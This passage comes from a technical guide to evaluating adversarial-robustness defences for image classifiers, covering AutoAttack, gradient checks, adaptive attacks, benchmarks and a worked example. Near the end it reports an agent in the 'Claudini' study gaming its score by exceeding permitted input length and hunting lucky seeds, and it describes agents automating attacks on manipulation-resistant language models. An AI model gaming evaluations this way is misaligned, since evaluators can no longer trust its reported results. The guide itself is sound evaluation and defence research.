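The method is simplest for models with a linear last layer, and other designs need their own version. For a randomised defence, the planted example may work on one run and fail on the next, so the evaluator would have to fix the noise or plant an example that works on most runs.

### AutoAttack's warnings

AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the three gradient attacks have finished. On 10,000 images, that means the gradient attacks missed more than 20 adversarial examples. Croce and colleagues added the warning after seeing Square Attack lower the k-winners-take-all network's robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points. In 2021, that network was the only model on their leaderboard that triggered the warning.

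The program also warns the user if the model has zero gradients, changes its output between runs, or appears to solve an optimisation problem while classifying. It also checks whether the outputs seem to be probabilities instead of raw scores, since converting scores to probabilities can make gradients vanish.

The Square Attack warning is less useful for random ensembles like those described earlier, so the evaluator depends on the warning about randomness. Boytsov and colleagues say they ran AutoAttack on a randomised model without realising that the attack could fail. Pintor and colleagues add that gradient-free attacks take a lot of computation and may not find the adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence that the gradient attacks worked.

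### Loss curves and gradient alignment

An attack may seem reliable if its loss rises smoothly and its gradients keep pointing the same way. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) examined whether these patterns indicate how robust a model is. He trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST in three ways and attacked each version with 20-step PGD. Perturbation limits are on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy is in per cent.

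| Training | Clean | Limit of 0.1 | Limit of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, limit of 0.1 | 86.02 | 72.98 | 8.35 |
| Adversarial, limit of 0.2 | 84.43 | 75.26 | 68.24 |

Durgule recorded similar loss curves for the two adversarially trained networks at a limit of 0.1, where their average final losses differed by only 0.052. Similar curves are expected there, because the networks' robust accuracy differs by only 2.3 points at that limit. Durgule instead contrasts the curves with the 60-point gap in robust accuracy at a limit of 0.2.

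At the first step, gradient alignment (the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way) averaged 0.758 for the network trained at a limit of 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The second network was much more robust at the larger limit despite its lower alignment, so an evaluator can't treat high alignment as a sign of robustness.

The number of steps before the model misclassified each image separated the models more clearly, but this measure is closely related to robust accuracy. The study used one dataset and one small architecture, and didn't include AutoAttack or a defence known to mask gradients. It therefore doesn't show whether these curves can reveal a failed attack.

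### Matching tests to faults

Carlini and colleagues call the items on their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect that some completely ineffective defences would satisfy every item, while Madry's adversarial training, one of the strongest defences at the time, did not. Different tests also catch different faults:

| Fault | A test that can catch it | A test that can miss it |
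|---|---|---|
| Gradient doesn't match the model's calculation | Finite differences | Doubling the steps |
| Gradient is correct but zero because of rounding | Gradient-free attack | Finite differences with a tiny step |
| Too few steps | Doubling the steps | Finite differences |
| Attack ignores a detector | Inverted planted-example test | Ordinary planted-example test |
| Attack avoids the predicted class instead of the correct one | Looking for corrected mistakes | Planted-example test |
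| Attack pursues a poor choice of wrong class | Targeting each wrong class in turn | Planted-example test |

An attack could pass nearly all of these tests and still overestimate robust accuracy by several points. An untargeted attack that moves inputs toward poorly chosen classes, as probably happened with the MMA network described earlier, can have accurate gradients, converge before its last step, beat Square Attack and reduce accuracy to zero when the perturbation limit is removed. The planted-example test can't detect this problem because its modified model has only one incorrect class for the attack to choose.

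## How should an evaluator choose and combine attacks?

No single attack is strongest on every model, so an evaluator needs both a standard suite and an adaptive attack, which is designed for the defence being tested. The suite gives a figure that other researchers can compare with their own, and the adaptive attack can expose weaknesses that the suite misses. Both usually rely on gradients, so the evaluator should check the gradients first.

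### The order of work

1. Write down the threat model before running any attack: the perturbation limit, the attacker's goal and what the attacker knows. For a randomised defence, add the number of attempts the attacker gets. For a defence with a detector, add the share of unaltered images that the detector may wrongly reject.
2. List every part of the model that is random, repeats a calculation or has no useful derivative, including cleaning steps, detectors and voting rules.
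3. Choose a gradient for each of these parts, and check that a step along the combined gradient raises the loss of the complete model.
4. Run a standard suite such as AutoAttack with these gradients as a baseline.
5. Add a gradient-free attack, and transfer adversarial examples from a similar model that lacks the defence.
6. Design an adaptive attack, using what the earlier runs revealed.
7. Rerun the original model on every saved image, and count an image as broken if any attack broke it.
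8. Report the result with the number of images, the margin of error, and the steps, restarts, queries and random draws that each attack used.

The evaluator should check the gradient before running the AutoAttack suite because three of its four attacks use the same gradient, so one fault can weaken all three. If a gradient-free or transferred attack then succeeds on images where the suite failed, the evaluator should go back to step 3 before designing anything more elaborate.

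The right gradient depends on the type of model:

| Model | Gradient | Attacks | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Backpropagation | AutoAttack | Using only the cross-entropy loss |
| DEQ | Unrolled solver steps, compared with the implicit gradient | PGD and APGD on the state that the classifier reads, then Square Attack | Trusting the implicit gradient when the solver has not converged |
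| Neural ODE | Backpropagation through the solver's accepted steps, or through a fixed-step solver with the same weights | AutoAttack, plus examples transferred from the classifier without the ODE | Relying on the adjoint method |
| Diffusion purifier | Checkpointing, including any guidance, averaged over many noise draws | PGD and APGD with EOT | Treating one purification per image as a worst case |
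| Spiking network | Several surrogates of different sharpness, or one that adapts | APGD with each surrogate, then Square Attack | Using only the training surrogate |
| Other randomised defence | EOT, with BPDA for parts that have no useful derivative | PGD with EOT, plus transferred examples | Assuming that AutoAttack's version for random models includes Square Attack |

### Choosing an implementation

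Two implementations of the same attack can give very different results. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six software libraries and the attacks' original code. It tested all 102 on five CIFAR-10 models and 35 of them on four ImageNet models.

The benchmark limits each attack to 2,000 passes through the model per image, forward and backward combined, so an attack can't look better just because it does more work at each step. It also keeps the best adversarial image found during the run, even if the attack would have returned a worse one.

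The ranking uses a measure called optimality, which compares robust accuracy curves over a range of perturbation limits. For one model, let C be the clean accuracy and ε₀ the smallest limit at which the tested attacks together break every image. Let A be the area under the curve for one attack between zero and ε₀, and A\* the area for all the attacks combined image by image. Then

optimality = (Cε₀ − A) / (Cε₀ − A\*)

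Suppose clean accuracy is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10 colour steps, so Cε₀ is 9. If the combined attacks give an area of 4.5 and one attack gives 5.4, that attack's optimality is (9 − 5.4)/(9 − 4.5), or 80%. An attack that found the smallest known change for every image would score 100%, and one that never succeeded within ε₀ would score zero. An attack's final score is its average optimality over models.

For L-infinity limits on CIFAR-10, targeted APGD scored highest at 97.6%, just ahead of untargeted APGD at 97.5%. BIM, which is essentially PGD without a random start, scored 94.6%. The best attacks under other limits were DDN (92.9%) for L2, PDPGD (93.2%) for L1, and σ-zero (98.4%) for L0, which restricts how many values the attacker may change. None of the four best attacks across these limits uses a fixed step size. No attack reached 100%, so combining attacks would still have improved the estimates.

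The two versions of APGD mentioned earlier scored 90.9% and 26% in the L1 tests. The weaker version, from the ART library, used five random starts by default instead of one, and the extra starts used up the query budget before the attack could try smaller perturbation limits. The gap was smaller under L-infinity limits, at 97.5% against 77.5%. On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 39.1% with its default cross-entropy loss, while the AdvLib version scored 97% with its default DLR loss.

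Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash. The best results came from the attacks' original code and from two libraries, AdvLib and Foolbox. But Foolbox also appears in nine of the 15 lowest-ranked CIFAR-10 entries, as often as ART does, so an evaluator can't choose by library alone. As a precaution, an evaluator can run the chosen program on a public model whose robust accuracy is well established and check whether the result is close to that figure.

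A high optimality score is weaker evidence of an attack's strength on the unusual models in the table above, because only one of the five CIFAR-10 models was a defence known for gradient obfuscation and the benchmark leaves out gradient-free attacks. The score also covers a range of perturbation limits, so the top-ranked attack may not be the best at exactly 8/255.

### Designing an adaptive attack

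Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the designers have completely specified the defence. If the designers then change the defence, the evaluator needs a new attack that accounts for the change. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to testing a model on held-out data.

By 2020 most designers of defences tried adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13. The designers of 12 confirmed that the attacks worked, and those of the other did not reply. The attacks used only known techniques. The designers had usually misapplied these techniques, for example by reusing an attack built for an older defence without adapting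 it to the new one.

Tramèr and colleagues at first expected one defence, asymmetrical adversarial training, to survive their attacks because it seemed so well tested. It adds a detector for each class to an ordinary classifier. If the classifier labels an image "dog", the system rejects the image unless the dog detector gives it a high enough score. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes.

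This loss can rise without bringing the attack closer to success. Suppose the classifier now labels a picture of a cat "dog", and the system accepts a label only if that class's detector gives a score of at least 0.5. If the dog detector gives 0.2 and the truck detector gives 0.9, the attack will keep raising the truck score, which has no effect on whether the system accepts "dog". Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at a time, made the classifier predict it, and then raised that class's detector score. Repeating this for all nine wrong classes, using 100 PGD steps for each, reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% when the detectors were set to reject 5% of unaltered images.

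They recommend keeping attacks simple, because it is easier to work out why a simple attack fails. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* had tested its own detector with an attack that summed four loss terms. The detector rejects an image if random noise changes the model's prediction too much, or if turning the image into an adversarial example takes too many steps. An image close to a class boundary tends to fail the noise test, while one far from any boundary fails the step test.

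The simpler attack runs 100 steps of PGD, without a combined loss, to find an image that the model misclassifies with high confidence. It then moves back along the straight line towards the original. If the current image fails only the step test, the attack moves it closer to the original, and if it fails only the noise test, the attack moves it further away. Halving the interval each time usually leads to a point that passes both tests. The attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

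Attacking parts of a defence separately also helps. ME-Net hides random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Tramèr and colleagues first used BPDA alone and reproduced the designers' figure of about 35% robust accuracy. Averaging the gradient over 40 random masks reduced accuracy to 15%. They then removed the reconstruction step and attacked the bare classifier, but couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. The classifier had apparently gained a little real robustness from training on reconstructed images, so they thought a better attack on the full defence was unlikely to reduce accuracy much further.

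The same averaging reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version of ME-Net from 50% to 32%, which is below the more than 40% that the same architecture reaches with adversarial training alone. The attack used in training was probably too weak, as with thermometer encoding.

### The dispute over fixed suites

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can evaluate every defence, because for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They also cite results from AutoAttack, which its designers had tested on four of the same 13 defences. On two of those four, it succeeded only partially, while the adaptive attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack can't be applied directly to many of the others, such as those with detectors. Tramèr and colleagues therefore want papers to concentrate on adaptive attacks and put standard ones in an appendix.

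Croce and colleagues defend a common baseline on practical grounds. An earlier project, RobustML, relied entirely on other researchers to submit attacks on the defences it collected, but too few did so to give a useful picture of the field. A fixed suite of attacks lets the RobustBench team test every model in the same way, without depending on the skill or honesty of the model's designers. They accept that some defences need adaptive attacks, and they keep randomised models and models with zero gradients off the leaderboard partly because they know of no standard test that works reliably on such models.

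Evaluators can combine a standard baseline such as AutoAttack with adaptive attacks if they use the baseline for the models it suits. AutoAttack's figures have mostly proved reliable on ordinary adversarially trained networks, so evaluators can use it to compare dozens of these models. For a defence with a new mechanism, a good AutoAttack result is weak evidence of robustness, because nobody designed the suite to test that mechanism. Adaptive attacks can also make comparisons less fair, since an expert may spend a week on one defence and an hour on another. It is best to report the accuracy under both AutoAttack and the adaptive attack, and to base any claim of robustness on the lower figure.

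*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them.

### Is the standard setting realistic?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that changes of up to 8/255 are unrealistically strong because a simple detector can spot them. Their detector breaks an image into patterns of different frequencies and looks for unusual ones. They attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no defence and counted an attack as successful only if it both fooled the network and escaped detection.

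| Attack | Success without detector (%) | Success with detector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 100 | 0 |
| PGD | 99.27 | 0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100 | 42.67 |
| DeepFool | 100 | 53.33 |

Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool look for the smallest change that fools the model, while AutoAttack may use the whole perturbation limit. Lorenz and colleagues found that AutoAttack's images became easier to detect at higher resolutions, and that smaller limits did not generally solve the problem. They worry that such a severe benchmark may discourage work on defences that would be useful in practice.

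Their results show that AutoAttack's images are easy to detect, but robust accuracy depends on whether any permitted adversarial example exists. An attacker who knew about the detector could choose a less detectable one, and the last two rows suggest that this would be easy on an undefended network. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector, so a fair test would use an adaptive attack, like those that defeated the detectors in the 2020 study.

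Croce and colleagues acknowledge that robustness to small changes is necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use. They also value this robustness for other reasons, such as making models easier to interpret.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, used two weaker attacks, PGD and a single-step attack, because AutoAttack reduced nearly every model without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, leaving little difference between them to measure. But differences under a weak attack may reflect how hard the models' weaknesses are to find rather than how robust the models are. Running a strong attack with a smaller perturbation limit would separate them more reliably.

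### When to stop

On ordinary networks, adding more attacks soon brings little benefit. Croce and colleagues report that the best and second-best attacks on Madry's CIFAR-10 network differed by 0.03 points. For the three leading CIFAR-10 models in 2021, adding another targeted attack to AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by 0.01 to 0.06 points. Unusual defences are less predictable. The "ensemble everything everywhere" defence described earlier lost another 50 points to further attacks after AutoAttack.

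An evaluator can reasonably stop when doubling the strongest attack's budget succeeds on almost no additional images, and trying different kinds of attack also succeeds on almost none.

Skipping images that an earlier attack has already broken, as AutoAttack does, saves a lot of computation. Madry's network correctly classifies 871 of 1,000 images, and running AutoAttack's three gradient attacks in full on all 871 would take about 1.65 million steps. The first attack leaves about 448 images unbroken and the second about 442, so skipping broken images reduces the total to at most 890,000 steps. For a deterministic model, the order of the attacks affects the amount of computation but not which images end up broken, so the quickest attacks should go first. However, the results no longer show which images the later attacks could have broken on their own.

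An evaluator can also find good attack settings with less computation by discarding weak ones early. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) test many settings on a few images, keep the best quarter, double the number of images and repeat. Starting from 64 settings and 100 images, three rounds take 6,400 + 3,200 + 1,600 = 11,200 attacks on single images. Testing all 64 settings on 400 images would take 25,600.

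### Automating adaptive attacks

Yao and colleagues used this search in a program that assembles attacks from a library of known components. The program tries removing layers or replacing their gradients with BPDA, then searches over attack algorithms, loss functions and settings. On 10 of 24 defences, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others it did about as well or slightly better. They say it automates only some of an expert's work, because it can't invent components that aren't in its library.

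AI agents can read a defence's code and write new attack programs. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests how well they do this on 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. Tramèr, a co-author, had argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated. An agent breaks a defence if it reduces accuracy to less than half the clean accuracy. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the simplified defences but 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4, the best single model named in the results for real defences, broke 30% of them.

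An earlier version of the benchmark shows where agents got stuck. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) divided the work into four stages and counted how many of the 51 real defences an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through each:

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Succeed with a single gradient step | 13 |
| Succeed with PGD | 11 |

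Many failures came from messy or outdated code. When PGD failed because of gradient masking, the agent never found the cause. The attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. For comparison, *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) records a human expert taking two and a half hours from first opening the code to breaking the defence, and describes this as typical.

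These success rates are for models from early and mid-2025, so current agents can probably break more. The clearest evidence of progress in 2026 comes from attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly wrote, tested and revised attack algorithms, starting from a library of more than 30 published ones. Their best algorithm, developed on other models and a different task, succeeded every time against a model trained to resist manipulation. The best existing method succeeded 82% of the time after tuning. *Automatic Attack Discovery for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning via Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that automatically designed attacks beat hand-made ones on classifiers that learn new classes from a few examples.

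Most of the progress in *Claudini* came from recombining and tuning known methods, and agents did much worse without the library. Known methods may be enough to test many defences, since the 2020 study also needed only known techniques. *Claudini* argues that any new defence should at least have to survive agent-driven attacks of this kind. This seems reasonable because the attacks take few resources to run, but an agent's failure to break a defence is no better proof of robustness than any other attacker's failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that human experts still regularly broke language-model defences that automated attacks had not.

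Agents can also cheat. After one agent in *Claudini* ran out of real improvements, it began to exceed the permitted input length and search for lucky random seeds. Its score improved on the examples it was working with, but not on new ones. An evaluator who uses an agent should check the final images with separate code that the agent can't change.

### A worked evaluation

Suppose a team trains a deep equilibrium model (DEQ) on CIFAR-10 and reports 64% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD with the implicit gradient. An independent evaluator has 1,000 randomly chosen test images, of which the model classifies 820 correctly. The attacker has white-box access, can change each image within an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. The solver always takes 12 steps, and the model uses no randomness or rounding.

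The evaluator runs 100 steps of PGD with the team's gradient, which leaves 610 images correctly classified, a modest improvement on the team's figure. However, the solver's relative error is 0.4, so its output is far from an equilibrium. The evaluator then compares two gradients by taking one PGD step with each on 50 images. The loss falls on 31 images with the implicit gradient and rises on 49 with a gradient unrolled through all 12 solver steps.

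The evaluator therefore runs AutoAttack with the unrolled gradient. AutoAttack's three gradient attacks leave 452 images correctly classified. Square Attack breaks another 14, which is more than enough to trigger the tool's warning. Adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary network break three more.

So the gradient attacks missed at least 17 vulnerable images. The evaluator suspects the gradient fades over 12 steps, so they try shorter unrolled gradients from several intermediate states and choose the best settings on 100 separate images. A PGD attack with these settings, aimed at each of the nine wrong classes for 100 steps, breaks 23 of the remaining 435 images. It also breaks 15 of the 17 images that the earlier gradient attacks missed, which supports the evaluator's suspicion. Increasing the attack to 200 steps breaks only two more.

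Finally, the evaluator reloads every saved image and runs the original model on it. One image exceeds the limit because of a rounding error. A new attack on that image fails, so the evaluator counts it as a survivor again.

| Stage | Newly broken | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | – | 820 |
| PGD, implicit gradient | 210 | 610 |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks, unrolled gradient | 158 | 452 |
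| Square Attack | 14 | 438 |
| Transferred examples | 3 | 435 |
| Adaptive attack, 100 steps per class | 23 | 412 |
| Adaptive attack, 200 steps per class | 2 | 410 |
| Check of saved images | −1 | 411 |

The evaluator reports a robust accuracy of at most 41.1% on these 1,000 images, with a margin of error of 3.0 points for the choice of images. The evaluator also states that the attacks used up to 4,700 gradient steps and 5,000 Square Attack queries on each surviving image, and includes the saved images so others can check them.
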